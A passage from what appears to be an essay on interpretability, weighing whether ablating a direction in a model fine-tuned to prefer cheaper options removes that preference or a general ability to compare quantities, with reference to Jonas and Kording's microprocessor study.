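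The chip may be an unfair comparison. Its designers built it to run any program, whereas the thrift team fine-tuned its model towards one preference, so a component devoted to thrift is more plausible than a transistor devoted to Donkey Kong. However, fine-tuning also reuses what the model already has. A direction that matters for thrift but not privacy could represent comparisons between quantities in general, because the thrift questions involve prices and the privacy questions don't.

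Jonas and Kording suggest that their results would have meant more if they could have made the chip perform one operation at a time. The thrift team can come closer to this. After removing the direction, it can ask the model which option costs less, which of two journeys takes longer, and which option it would recommend to someone who has asked for the more expensive one. If the model answers all three correctly but no longer favours the cheaper option when choosing for itself, the ablation has probably removed the preference rather than the ability to compare. If the model can't tell which option costs less or which journey takes longer, the team has found something much more general than thrift.
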